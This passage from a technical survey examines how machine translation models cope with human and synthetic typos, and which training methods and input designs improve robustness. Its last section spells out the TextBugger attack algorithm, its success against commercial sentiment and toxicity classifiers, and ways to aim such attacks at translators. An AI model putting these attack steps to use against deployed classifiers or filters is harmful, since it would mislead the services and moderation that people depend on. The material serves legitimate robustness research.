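| Source language | Clean | Natural errors | After spelling correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
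| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

Correction recovered about a sixth of the loss in French and a third in German, but made Czech slightly worse. The checker often had a single suggestion for a French or German word but a long list of possible endings for a Czech one, and the first on the list was often wrong. A checker that looks for unknown words probably also misses real-word errors.

To show that people cope better, the researchers gave the German version of the scrambled internet text to a native speaker who had never seen it, and the speaker translated it without trouble. The machines all failed. Nematus copied most of the scrambled words into its output, char2char repeated a phrase about Cambridge, and charCNN wrote fluent English about crude oil and recycling. The comparison rests on one reader, one passage and one kind of noise. The study did not test whether people could read a talk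 with every word fully scrambled or a wrong key in every word, the conditions in which the machines scored lowest.

### How many words were wrong

The main results come from text with far more errors than people normally make. For the artificial errors, Belinkov and Bisk changed every word that their rules allowed. For the natural errors, they built a list of words with known misspellings and replaced every listed word with one of its misspellings, chosen at random. This changed 40% of the German test tokens, 41% of the French and 51% of the Czech.

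The German list had entries for only 1,344 words, so all of that 40% came from a fairly small set of common words, each wrong every time it appeared. The share was 25% among German words of more than four letters, so many of the errors were in short words. Real writers make occasional mistakes but usually spell the same common word correctly.

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) tested the missing lower rates in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*. They inserted misspellings from the same collections into the same TED talks, but with an adjustable probability. Their translation model was a transformer that built its word vectors from letters. The table gives the German results for the version trained on clean text, with the loss per percentage point calculated from their scores.

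| Tokens misspelled | BLEU | BLEU lost per 1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.20 | – |
| 2.4% | 32.73 | 0.60 |
| 9.7% | 27.93 | 0.65 |
| 39.4% | 12.49 | 0.55 |

The loss is close to proportional to the percentage of misspelled tokens, at 0.5 to 0.7 points per percent for French and about 0.5 for Czech. Even a few misspellings lower the score, and it does not collapse suddenly as they increase. The drop in the 2018 tables is mostly due to the very large number of errors.

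Two studies measured how many errors people leave in the text they type. For *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (2018), Dhakal, Feit and colleagues asked 168,960 volunteers to copy 15 English sentences as quickly and accurately as possible. On average, 1.17% of the characters in the finished sentences were wrong, and 90% of volunteers stayed under 2.66%. *How do people type on mobile devices?* (2019) reports a figure of 2.3% for phones and tablets. If errors are independent and a word has five characters, the usual convention in typing research, these rates mean errors in about 6% of words typed on a keyboard and 11% on a mobile device.

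On the German model above, that would lower the score by 3 to 4 BLEU points for keyboard text and about 7 for mobile text, roughly a tenth and a fifth of the clean score. The estimate is rough because it applies English typing slips to a curve drawn from German misspellings. It is probably too high for proofread text, and Karpukhin and colleagues note that even social media posts don't have especially many spelling errors. Losing a fifth of the score is still serious for someone typing into a translation app, though much less so than losing two thirds.

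Language learners make more mistakes, and more kinds of them. Anastasopoulos (2019), in *An Analysis of Source-Side Grammatical Errors in NMT*, tested English–German translation on 218,500 English sentences, mostly by learners, with the original errors left in. The sentences average 2.4 corrections each, covering grammar and word choice as well as spelling. The system he tested, a combination of six transformers, won the 2018 WMT evaluation for that language pair. He objects that Belinkov and Bisk trained on only about 200,000 sentence pairs, which is a fair criticism of charCNN but not of their two ready-made models or Google Translate.

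Most learner essays have no translations, so he compared the system's output for each original sentence with its output for the corrected one. The two were identical in 18% of cases. The figure was 32% for sentences with one error, 13% with two, 6% with three and below 1% with more than five. A single error also changed nearby words in the translation, typically within about five words of where the error would be expected to show.

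These percentages measure consistency, not quality. In one of his examples the system switches between *möchte* and *will*, two German verbs that are practically interchangeable there. Wrong conjunctions, nouns, adverbs and verbs altered the translation most often. In these errors the writer had used a real word with the wrong meaning, so some of the changes are correct. Wrong verb endings, which leave the intended meaning clear, altered it least often. Measuring quality requires reference translations, which *Neural Machine Translation of Text from Non-Native Speakers* (2018) provides in Spanish for JFLEG, a learner corpus of about 1,300 sentences.

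### The mistakes people make

Natural errors differ from artificial ones in kind as well as number. Belinkov and Bisk sorted about 40 of the German errors in their data by hand. About 34% were phonetic, like *Trozdem* for *Trotzdem* ("nevertheless"), and 32% were omissions, like *Babysiter*. The rest included wrong verb forms, swapped letters, extra letters and spelling variants. With so few examples, each percentage could be off by about 15 points. The two main groups also overlap, since *erfaren* for *erfahren* ("to experience") counts as an omission but could also be phonetic because the *h* is silent.

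Belinkov and Bisk used four operations to create artificial errors, none of which drops a letter or spells a word phonetically. They give this as a reason why models trained on those errors did badly on human ones.

Their misspellings came from Wikipedia's edit history and from essays by language learners that annotators had corrected. All of the French errors (mostly wrong accents, confusions between words that sound alike, and wrong verb endings) and some of the German ones came from Wikipedia. The Czech errors and the remaining German ones came from the essays. Annotators see the whole essay, so they can usually tell which word the writer meant.

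Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) built WikiTypo, a collection of errors from Wikipedia, for *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*. Their program compares successive versions of an article and lists the words that each edit removed and added. It keeps a pair if inserting, deleting or replacing one character turns one word into the other, if neither word contains special characters, and if both have at least two characters. The program collected 15,000 pairs for German, 9,370 for English and 3,300 for Hindi from 320,000 pages. The researchers replaced words in their test sentences with the listed errors, up to a set limit, so that between 8% and 15% of the words were wrong.

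The filters determine what counts as a typo. Turning *docotr* into *doctor* takes two single-letter edits, so the one-edit rule excludes swapped letters, the most commonly used artificial error. The rule also accepts pairs in which both words are spelled correctly. One of the German examples has *hörten* ("heard") corrected to *hören* ("hear"), and an editor who changes "now" to "not" to fix a factual error would produce another such pair.

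Another difficulty is that finished text contains only the errors its writer missed. Baba and Suzuki (2012), in *How Are Spelling Errors Generated and Corrected?*, recorded the keystrokes of paid workers who were writing about pictures and could make corrections only with the backspace key. They compared the 44,104 English errors that the workers caught with 10,608 pairs from published lists of common misspellings. Most of the caught errors were wrong letters, while the most common errors on the lists were missing letters. People also tended to fix mistakes at the beginning and end of a word and overlook those in the middle. They noticed a wrong consonant (*eazy*) more easily than a wrong vowel (*visable*).

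The comparison is somewhat indirect because published lists aren't a sample of finished text, but it suggests that no single distribution of errors is realistic for all text. A hurried chat message is closer to the keystroke record, while an article that its author has reread is closer to the lists.

### MulTypo, a more realistic generator

The most careful attempt to imitate typing is MulTypo, which Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) present in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. It covers twelve languages in ten scripts, each with its own keyboard layout. Given a text and an error rate, the program works as follows:

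1. It multiplies the number of words by the error rate to get the number of typos. At 25%, "The doctor arrived late" gets one.
2. It picks a word, with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length. In this sentence "arrived" has a 30% chance and "the" 20%, so long words get more typos, though not in proportion to their length.
3. It picks a letter. The first has a weight of 0, the second 0.1 and the last 0.2, with even steps in between. In "doctor" the final *r* has a 27% chance and the first *o* 13%.
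4. It picks an operation: insertion with a probability of 15.25%, and replacement, deletion or swap with 28.25% each.
5. It makes the change, halves that word's weight so that the typos spread out, and repeats until it has made enough.

MulTypo takes wrong and extra letters from the keys immediately to the left and right of the intended key. It swaps only letters that a touch typist would hit with different hands, since swaps often happen when one hand gets ahead of the other. On an English keyboard the left hand types both *c* and *t*, so MulTypo never turns "doctor" into *dotcor*, but it can produce *docotr* and *doctro*. Belinkov and Bisk's rule allows *dotcor* but not *doctro*. MulTypo can also swap the last letter with the following space, giving "docto rarrived". It leaves numbers alone, including number words such as "three", because changing them would change the question rather than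 its spelling.

Some of these settings fit the evidence better than others. Zhao and colleagues took the low rate of insertions from Baba and Suzuki, but the equal rates for the other three operations match neither of Baba and Suzuki's collections. Wrong letters make up most of the errors in one collection, and missing letters are the most common error in the other. Dhakal and colleagues also found wrong letters about twice as common as missing ones. The rule that the first letter is always right comes from a different source and conflicts with the keystroke record, where letters were most often missing at the start of a word.

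To test whether MulTypo's typos look human, Zhao and colleagues took 30 sentences in each language from FLORES-200, a multilingual translation test set. They put MulTypo errors into 15 of them. For the other 15, they used a naive program that applied the same four operations but ignored the keyboard layout. At least 15 people per language then judged whether the typos in each sentence looked natural. The table shows the average number of sentences out of 15 that a participant called natural, for half of the languages.

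| Language | MulTypo | Naive program |
|---|---|---|
| English | 10.00 | 4.79 |
| Armenian | 10.20 | 4.87 |
| German | 8.93 | 5.27 |
| Russian | 9.67 | 7.67 |
| Tamil | 6.13 | 5.07 |
| Arabic | 6.00 | 6.60 |

Arabic is the exception. The naive typos did slightly better there, though the difference isn't statistically significant. The paper is inconsistent about how many languages the study covered. Its text lists seven, with MulTypo ahead in six, but the results and the participant statistics both cover twelve, with MulTypo significantly ahead in eleven. The text leaves out Armenian, Bengali, Georgian, Hebrew and Tamil, most likely because they were added to the study after it was written. Zhao and colleagues kept the mismatch in the version published in July 2026 at ACL, the main conference in the field. The complete tables are the better guide, but the results for the five added languages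 are less certain, because more than half of the participants for Armenian, Bengali and Georgian were not native or near-native speakers.

The question itself is a problem, because the instructions defined natural typos as mistakes that people might make on a physical keyboard and gave adjacent-key errors as an example. MulTypo follows that rule and the naive program doesn't, so the participants were partly checking whether MulTypo does what its designers intended. The study also had no sentences with real typos for comparison. Participants called a third of MulTypo's English sentences unnatural, but it's impossible to tell how many sentences with real typos they would have rejected, particularly as two thirds of the sentences had typos at a rate of 40% or 70%.

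Zhao and colleagues also tested a small LLM, Gemma 3 4B, on MulTypo's errors, the naive program's errors and misspellings from WikiTypo. In 12 of 15 comparisons, across five tasks including translation, the model did better on MulTypo's errors than on either of the others, although the paper summarises MulTypo as generally falling between them. Part of the gap must come from the protected numbers, since it was largest in arithmetic problems, and part from WikiTypo's exchanges of one real word for another. A robustness score measured with MulTypo may therefore somewhat overstate how well a model handles the errors found in edited text.

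MulTypo simulates only typing on a physical keyboard. Phone users can press the wrong part of the screen, and autocorrection then turns some of their typos into other words. People who type Chinese usually enter the sound of a word and choose the characters from a list, so a slip can produce a correctly written character unrelated to the sentence. Zhao and colleagues leave both cases to future work.

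## Whether training on artificial errors helps with human ones

Programs that add errors to test sets can also add them to training data. A developer who wants a translation model to handle typos can run such a program over the source side of the training text, leave the translations unchanged and train as usual. Whether this helps depends on what the model learns from the altered text.

A model trained on artificial errors could learn a general tolerance for misspellings. To translate a sentence with a few broken words, it has to use the intact letters and the words nearby, and this should help even with kinds of misspelling it never saw in training. Karpukhin and colleagues liken the noise to dropout, a standard training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. If so, a few lines of code would be enough to generate the errors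 for any language with an alphabet, and nobody would have to collect human ones.

Alternatively, the model could learn to correct only the kinds of artificial errors it was trained on. Human errors have their own patterns. For example, someone might write the French *manger* for *mangé* because they sound the same, but no single random letter edit produces that error. Developers would then need real errors in every language, ideally from the system's users, and new ones as habits changed. Peters and Martins call the question open because published studies contradict each other.

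### One kind of noise at a time

The best evidence for narrow learning comes from Belinkov and Bisk. For each kind of noise, they made a noisy copy of the training set, changing every word that their rules allowed, and trained a new charCNN on it. These are the French BLEU scores.

| Trained on | Clean test | Full scramble | Neighbouring key | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 42.54 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
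| Full scramble | 39.53 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Neighbouring key | 38.49 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Natural errors | 28.77 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| Scramble and key | 39.23 | 39.13 | 38.22 | 18.71 |
| All three | 36.97 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

Each model does well on the noise it trained on. The model trained on scrambled words can translate text that many people would struggle to read, yet on human misspellings it scores slightly below the model trained on clean text. Some tolerance carries over between related kinds of error. The model trained on full scrambles scores 39.46 on single swaps, although the model trained on swaps scores only 2.72 on full scrambles.

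In the mixed training sets, each sentence received one kind of noise, picked at random. The mixture of all three kinds has the best average over the six test sets, 35.70, which Belinkov and Bisk present as the main success of the method. But the mixture of only scrambles and key errors averages 35.51, and only one of the six test sets contains human errors. On that set, the full mixture scores 31.77 and the mixture without human errors scores 18.71, so nearly all of the improvement on human errors came from including them in the training text.

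The score of 36.00 for the model trained on natural errors is less impressive than it looks, because Belinkov and Bisk drew the errors for the training and test texts from the same list. The German list contains only a few thousand misspellings, so a model trained on them repeatedly can learn them as extra German words. The German model trained this way scored 34.59 on natural errors, almost the same as the ordinary model's 34.79 on clean text. The researchers checked that the misspelled and clean test sets had similar shares of unseen words, but this also means that most of the misspellings had appeared in training. A fairer test would use misspellings from outside the list.

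Training on natural errors also lowered the French score on clean text by almost 14 points. The program replaced a listed word every time it occurred, so the model hardly ever saw the correct spelling of some very common words.

### Ignoring the order of letters

Belinkov and Bisk also tried building tolerance into the network. Their meanChar model represents a word of n letters by the average of its letter vectors, v = (1/n) Σ e(cᵢ). The average ignores letter order, so "doctor" and "doctro" get the same vector, but so do "listen" and "silent". The model scored 34.26 on clean French, about 8 points below charCNN. Its score on scrambled French was the same because scrambling doesn't change the vectors, while charCNN trained on clean text scored 1.71.

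A wrong or missing letter still changes the average, and meanChar scored only 4.27 on key errors and 12.58 on natural errors. It scored only 3.73 on Czech even without noise, possibly because Czech words have many different endings. Training it on noise gave erratic results. When trained on key errors, it scored 29.75 on French key errors but only 8.84 on German ones.

It is less obvious how charCNN learned to handle scrambled words, because its filters detect runs of letters in a particular order. Each filter covers six neighbouring letters and has a separate weight for each position. If the six weights are equal, the filter adds up the letters regardless of order, much as meanChar does. Belinkov and Bisk therefore measured the variance of the weights across the six positions, averaged over all 1,000 filters. It was very low after training on scrambled words, high after training on key errors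 or natural errors, and in between after training on the mixture.

This explains fairly well why training on scrambled words helps with little else. The network learned to ignore letter order, which doesn't help when a letter is missing. For the mixture, Belinkov and Bisk speculate that different filters specialise in different kinds of noise. An in-between average fits that idea, but it could also result from every filter becoming somewhat more even.

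### A milder mixture

Karpukhin and colleagues got a much more encouraging result with a gentler recipe. During training, each word had a 60% chance of staying intact and a 10% chance each of losing a letter, gaining a random letter, having a letter replaced by a random one, or having two neighbouring letters swapped. The program drew new errors on every pass through the data, so the model saw the same sentence damaged in different ways. The test text contained natural errors only, and none of these went into training. For German:

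| Tokens misspelled in the test | BLEU, clean training | BLEU, noisy training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 |
| 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 |
| 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 |
| 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 |

At the heaviest noise level, noisy training recovered half of the loss in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech. It changed scores on clean text only slightly, from a loss of 0.67 points in German to a gain of 0.33 in French. The German figures suggest gains of roughly 2 points at typical human error rates for keyboard typing and 4 points for phone typing. In Czech, the gain was only 0.6 points with 6% of tokens misspelled.

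To find out which types of noise mattered, the researchers retrained the German model with one type at a time, at a rate of 10%, and then with the full mixture minus one type at a time. The scores below are for the test text with the most misspellings, on which the model scores 12.49 after training on clean text and 23.34 after training on the full mixture.

| Noise type | Only this type | All types except this one |
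|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Substitution | 11.99 | 20.23 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

Deletion is by far the most useful artificial error to train on, followed by insertion. Deletion alone works better than the other three together. Deletion and insertion both shift the letters that follow, and Karpukhin and colleagues conjecture that this makes the filters less sensitive to exact position.

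A simpler explanation, which fits the narrow view of learning better, is that deletion noise may work because it resembles the errors people make. Omissions were among the most common German errors in Belinkov and Bisk's sample. Substitution is hard to explain this way. On its own it did slightly more harm than good, but removing it from the mixture lowered the score by 3 points, so the noise types seem to help each other.

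### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in at least four ways, and no experiment changes them one at a time.

Karpukhin and colleagues favour the explanation that the two studies' results differ because they used different kinds of noise, since Belinkov and Bisk used neither deletion nor insertion. The ablation supports this, but it can't explain the whole difference, because training on swaps alone raised the German score on natural errors by 1.55 points for Karpukhin and colleagues and lowered it by 0.65 for Belinkov and Bisk.

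That difference may come from the share of words left intact. Belinkov and Bisk's program swapped letters in every word of four letters or more, while the swap-only training of Karpukhin and colleagues left 90% of words alone. A model that never sees a long word spelled correctly can't learn to use intact words to work out a damaged one. Karpukhin and colleagues also generated new errors on every pass through the training data, which probably helped, while Belinkov and Bisk used one fixed damaged copy.

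The architectures also differ. Both models build word vectors from letters with the same sort of filters, but Belinkov and Bisk feed the vectors into a recurrent network, while Karpukhin and colleagues feed them into a transformer. It's hard to say how much this matters.

The strength of the test noise explains little of the difference between the two studies' results, at least for German. Both misspelled about 40% of the tokens, and models trained on clean text scored about the same (14.02 and 12.49). Training on Belinkov and Bisk's mixture of scrambles and key errors raised the score to 15.59, while Karpukhin and colleagues' milder mixture raised it to 23.34. Karpukhin and colleagues' tests at lower noise levels give a sense of the practical benefit, which is much smaller than the 11-point gain at the highest level.

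### Reddit is a different problem

Informal writing differs from edited text in more than its misspellings. Karpukhin and colleagues tested their models on MTNT, a collection of Reddit comments with professional translations, and found that training on artificial errors changed the score by half a point, down for English–French and up for French–English. They suspect that the models struggle with slang, new names, emoticons, and shortenings such as *catho* for *catholique*, which are too far from the standard word for a random edit to imitate.

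Vaibhav, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise*, tried to imitate Reddit more closely. Their initial French–English model, trained on European Parliament proceedings, scored 14.42 BLEU on the Reddit test. They then inserted spelling errors (with a probability of 4% per word), stray function words (1.5%), expletives (0.7%) and emoticons (0.2%) into 100,000 of the parliamentary sentences. Further training on these sentences lowered the score to 13.53.

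Training on artificial noise did help when training on real data followed, though. After a final round of training on about 19,000 real Reddit pairs, the model trained on the noise first scored 25.05, compared with 23.74 for one that skipped the noise. A model trained on clean TED talks instead of the noise scored 24.10, so about a quarter of the gain came from the extra training rather than the noise.

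The best method in the study used translation models to generate the noise. Vaibhav and colleagues translated French parliamentary sentences into English and back into French, with a tag that set the style to Reddit's. They paired the resulting French, which was informal and full of mistakes, with the original English. Training on these pairs raised the score from 14.42 to 20.49 before any direct training on Reddit text. But the two models that produced the French had been trained on the Reddit data, so the noise was modelled on real examples. This supports the idea that training noise helps to the extent that it resembles the text the system will translate.

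### Several ways to cut up a word

Another approach changes how the tokenizer splits words but not how they are spelled. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found that editing a single letter disturbs the token sequence far more than dropping a whole word does. Training on many unusual splits of correctly spelled words should make the pieces of a misspelled word less unfamiliar to the model.

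*BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) varies how words are split during training, using the ordinary BPE merge table. At each step the tokenizer lists the possible merges, discards each one with 10% probability, and carries out the highest-ranked merge that remains. It stops when none is left. The word *lower*, normally *low* + *er*, will sometimes come out as *lo* + *w* + *er* or *low* + *e* + *r*. After training, the tokenizer goes back to its normal behaviour. In a model trained this way, tokens with similar vectors were more likely to share letters than in a model trained with ordinary BPE, where rare tokens tended to cluster together.

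In a German–English test where one word in ten was misspelled at random, BPE-dropout scored 32.03 BLEU against 29.71 for ordinary BPE, although neither model had trained on misspellings. BPE-dropout also scored higher on clean text (34.19 against 32.69), so only about 0.8 of its 2.3-point lead on the misspelled text reflects greater tolerance of misspellings. Niu and colleagues later found a larger advantage in their own misspelling test.

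The extra computation is mostly in training. Translation took only about 3% longer, but the German–English model needed 17% more training batches. When the researchers applied the method to both languages of a data set with 4 million English–French pairs, training took six times as many batches. With 16 million pairs, random splits on both sides lowered the score on clean text, and the researchers recommend using them only on the source side when there is that much data.

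In *Adversarial Subword Regularization for Robust Neural Machine Translation*, Park, Sung and colleagues (2020) take a random quarter or third of the words in a sentence, consider up to nine ways of splitting each one, and use the model's gradients to estimate which split would raise the translation loss most. The model then trains on the sentence with those splits. On French–English text with random typos, they compared this with ordinary training and with an older method that samples splits at random.

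| Chance of a typo per word | Ordinary training | Random splits | Most harmful splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.9 | 38.1 | 38.5 |
| 10% | 30.7 | 33.2 | 34.8 |
| 30% | 20.3 | 23.3 | 28.7 |
| 50% | 11.4 | 14.7 | 21.8 |

The French phrase "De petites fenêpres, une taile déshumanisante" has typos in the words for "windows" and "size". The ordinary model translated it as "Small chicks, a dehumanizing carve", while the model trained on harmful splits translated it as "Small windows, a dehumanizing size".

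This is the strongest support for general tolerance, because the training text contained no typos. Unlike the letter noise of Karpukhin and colleagues, the method also helped on Reddit comments, raising the French–English score from 27.6 to 30.2, though random splits already reached 29.3. The method requires an extra gradient computation at each training step, and new splits cannot help with real-word errors like *nackt* for *nacht*.

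### Reading characters or bytes

A character-level model does not split words into subwords, so misspellings cannot change the splits. In the comparison by Heigold and colleagues, light letter swaps reduced a character-level model's translation quality about half as much as a subword model's.

Developers have still mostly avoided character models. Libovický, Schmid and Fraser (2021), in *Why don't people use character-level machine translation?*, reviewed 145 descriptions of systems entered at WMT between 2018 and 2020 and found two that used characters. In their own experiments, character models handled noise in the source better than subword models but translated clean text worse in every direction except into Arabic. On German–English, the character model scored 29.4 and the subword model 31.6. The paper also cites slowdowns of 5.6 times in training and 4.7 times in translation for character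 models.

*Improving Language and Modality Transfer in Translation by Character-level Modeling* (Tsiamas, Dale and Costa-jussà, 2025) describes a design from Meta that avoids most of the slowdown by having only the encoder read characters. The encoder compresses the sentence into a single vector, from which a subword decoder writes the translation, so the length of the input hardly affects the decoder. The source has 3.2 times as many tokens as in the subword version, but translation takes only 1.1 times as long. On clean text in 63 languages, the character version scored 0.917 on COMET and the subword version 0.913.

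This study also tested random noise in training. In one training sentence out of eight, every character had a 0.25% chance each of being deleted, being replaced and having another character inserted next to it. Tsiamas and colleagues chose these rates to match the errors of a speech recogniser. The noise made no difference on clean text, but when the encoder received the recogniser's output, training with noise raised average COMET across four languages from 0.903 to 0.912. The gain is small, and the errors came from a machine rather than people, but this is another case of simple random edits helping with errors that arose in a different way.

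Noisy training and byte input may have overlapping benefits. *LipiMix* (2026) compares the pretrained models ByT5, which reads bytes, and mT5, which reads subwords, on converting Nepali typed in Latin letters into its own script. The test sentences come from social media, where people spell the same Nepali word in many ways. Adding spelling variants to the training data, which grew from 19,500 to 85,870 sentence pairs, reduced mT5's character error rate by 3.95 points but ByT5's by only 0.07, from 6.03% to 5.96%. ByT5 was better in every setting. It is unclear how far these results apply to translation, which is harder than converting between scripts because the words change too.

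Tests of newer byte-level language models point the same way but don't quite answer the question. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) reports that minor character noise sharply reduced the accuracy of a token-based Llama 3.2 model, while two byte-level models held up much better, but the task was choosing the right ending for a short passage rather than translation. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) tests translation and reports consistent gains for a byte-level model from low-resource languages into English, but on clean text.

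### Text as a picture

Splitting text into characters doesn't protect a model against look-alike letters. A character model treats a Cyrillic *а* and a Latin *a* as unrelated symbols, and a byte model treats them as unrelated byte sequences. *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations* (Salesky, Etter and Post, 2021) gets round this by rendering the source sentence as a greyscale image and cutting it into overlapping vertical strips. A small image network turns each strip into a vector, and an ordinary transformer translates from these vectors.

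When every replaceable Russian letter was swapped for its Latin lookalike, the picture model's score barely fell, while the subword model's dropped towards zero. A character model scored 0.2 BLEU with half the tokens affected. The picture model also did better on scrambled German, scoring 25.9 against the subword model's 1.9.

On clean text it scored close to the subword models. In the smaller data sets it was ahead on German (35.1 against 33.6) and 0.4 to 1.3 points behind on the other six languages. At the best settings, training took about twice as long as with subwords and slightly less time than with characters.

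The advantage generally shrank on text with natural errors. On Reddit comments, Salesky and colleagues report that their model scored 26.3 for French, against 26.4 for the subword model. For German it scored 20.4 against 18.2, a lead of about 2 points compared with 24 on scrambled words, and the character model scored slightly higher, at 20.7. All the models had trained on TED talks, so unfamiliar vocabulary probably hid some of the difference.

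These remedies are also hard to apply to the pretrained models that most translation systems now start from. Peters and Martins note that special training takes longer for larger models, and that developers can't change the input design of a model that has already been pretrained. The need for these remedies therefore depends on how tolerant of errors large models become without special training.

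## TextBugger and what changes when it is aimed at a translator

TextBugger is one of the best-known methods for finding the small edits that harm a model's performance most. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, designed it to fool text classifiers, which assign a text one of a few labels. They tested it on systems that label film reviews as positive or negative and comments as toxic or not. Their abstract lists machine translation among the uses of the technology they attack, but they did not test TextBugger on a translator.

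### The algorithm

A classifier F gives each label a confidence and picks the label with the highest confidence. For a text x with the true label y, the attacker wants an altered text x′ that F gives a label other than y, while its similarity to the original, S(x, x′), stays above a threshold ε. Li and colleagues turn both texts into vectors with the pretrained Universal Sentence Encoder, use the cosine of the angle between the vectors as S, and set ε to 0.8.

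An attacker who has the model's parameters proceeds as follows:

1. Compute C_i = ∂F_y(x)/∂x_i for every word, which estimates how strongly the confidence in the true label depends on that word, and sort the words by this value.
2. Take the top word, make five altered versions of it, try each one in the text, and keep the version that lowers F_y the most.
3. Give up if the similarity has fallen to ε or below. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise go back to step 2 with the next word.

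An attacker who sees only the confidences has to estimate importance by deletion. The black-box version splits the document into sentences and classifies each one separately. It discards sentences whose label differs from the document's and starts with the one that has the highest confidence. Within a sentence, the importance of a word is the confidence lost when that word is removed:

C_j = F_y(w₁, …, w_m) − F_y(w₁, …, w_{j−1}, w_{j+1}, …, w_m)

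Steps 2 and 3 are the same as before. These are the five edits, with the paper's own examples:

| Edit | Rule | "foolish" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Insert | put a space inside the word | f oolish |
| Delete | drop a letter other than the first or last | folish |
| Swap | exchange two neighbouring letters, leaving the first and last alone | fooilsh |
| Substitute a character | use a look-alike or a neighbouring key | fo0lish |
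| Substitute the word | use one of its five nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors | silly |

Li and colleagues allow an inserted space only in words of fewer than six letters, because a longer word might split into two real ones, but their own example, *f oolish*, splits a seven-letter word.

### Results on classifiers

TextBugger succeeded on 100% of the IMDB film reviews against Amazon's sentiment service, taking 4.61 seconds per review on average. It changed 1.2% of the words, or two or three in a review of average length, and the altered reviews kept 97% similarity to the originals. Its success rate against Google's service was 70.1%.

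Most of TextBugger's success comes from ranking words to choose which ones to change. On three classifiers that Li and colleagues trained themselves, changing 10% of the words at random fooled the models on 1% to 3% of the IMDB reviews. With access to the models' parameters, TextBugger fooled them on 87% to 95% of the reviews while changing only 4% to 7% of the words.

Li and colleagues tested whether people could still read the altered texts by asking paid workers to label 500 of them and 500 clean ones. The workers correctly labeled 94.9% of the altered texts and 95.5% of the clean ones. This is good evidence that the edits left the sentiment or toxicity clear, but weak evidence that they preserved the rest of the meaning. A reader can tell that a review is hostile without knowing exactly what the writer disliked, but a translator has to convey those details too.

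*ReinforceBug* (2021), which presents a rival attack, calls TextBugger's success rate an overestimate because some of TextBugger's edits break constraints on meaning and function, for example by altering web links. When Li and colleagues ran the altered reviews through Microsoft's spelling checker, the success rate against Amazon fell from 100% to 20.8%. The checker corrected fewer than 10% of the substituted words, because those words are correctly spelled.

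### The version most people run

Later studies often use the version of TextBugger in TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) runs it with the library's default settings, and *DetectRL* (2024) uses it against detectors of machine-written text. This version differs from the original TextBugger paper in several ways.

| | Paper | TextAttack |
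|---|---|---|
| Ranking | gradients, or sentences first and then words by deletion | words by deletion only |
| Substituted characters | look-alikes and neighbouring keys | look-alikes only |
| Inserted spaces | words of fewer than six letters | no such limit |
| Very common words ("the", "no") | open to editing | off limits |
| Edit that breaks the similarity threshold | the attack gives up | the attack rejects that edit and tries others |

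The last difference makes the library's version more persistent, while the ban on common words makes it weaker. Li and colleagues kept such words because they affected the predictions, and one of their published examples changes "no" to "No". A success rate from TextAttack is therefore not directly comparable with one from the 2018 paper. The library's version also has only one goal, to cause a wrong label, so anyone attacking a translator with it has to supply a different goal.

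### Finding a substitute for the label

A translation model doesn't choose from a fixed list of labels, and a sentence can have more than one correct translation. So the attacker needs a score that falls as the translation gets worse, and a rule for how far it must fall for the attack to count as successful.

An attacker with access to the model's probabilities would naturally use the log-likelihood of the reference translation, log P(y | x), as the score. It takes one pass through the network and has a gradient, so attacks that rank character edits by gradient use a loss of this kind. However, a low likelihood may only mean that the model assigns higher probability to another correct wording.

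An attacker who sees only the output can score it against the reference with BLEU or chrF, but must run a full translation for every edit tried. BLEU is a poor guide for single sentences because it drops to zero when no four-word sequence matches, and further damage can't lower it. Neither score has a gradient, so Burnyshev and colleagues predict the BLEU score from the encoder's output and use the gradients of that prediction to choose which tokens to replace.

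Harder inputs can even be found without the translator or a reference. Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, use Sentinel, a model trained on human quality judgements to predict from the source alone how well systems will translate it. They follow its gradients, combined with a grammar score, to replace tokens one at a time. With three systems translating 200 texts into five languages, average quality on xCOMET, a metric that needs no reference, fell from 0.93 to 0.82. Paraphrasing the texts lowered it only to 0.88. But their search doesn't constrain meaning, and it turned "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today". The results, like the rewritten texts of Zogaj and colleagues, are therefore harder test sentences and don't test robustness.

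A predicted score can also mislead the search. Zogaj and colleagues trained one of their rewriting models to lower the Sentinel score. Its texts had the lowest Sentinel score of all their models, but their translations scored slightly higher on COMET than those of the originals. Training with rewards based on actual translations lowered every quality metric. Metrics that score the translation itself have weaknesses too. In *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, Huang and Baldwin (2023) altered translations instead of sources. In some cases, BERTScore rated the damaged translation as similar to the original, yet scored it notably worse against the reference. An attacker who relies on one metric may end up exploiting its faults.

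The stopping rule for an attack on a translator is more arbitrary than waiting for a classifier's label to change. *Vision-fused Attack* (2024) counts an attack as successful if BLEU falls by more than 50%, so a drop from 60 to 31 is a failure and a drop from 10 to 4 is a success. Michel and colleagues' success score is a better basis because it also counts the damage to the source.

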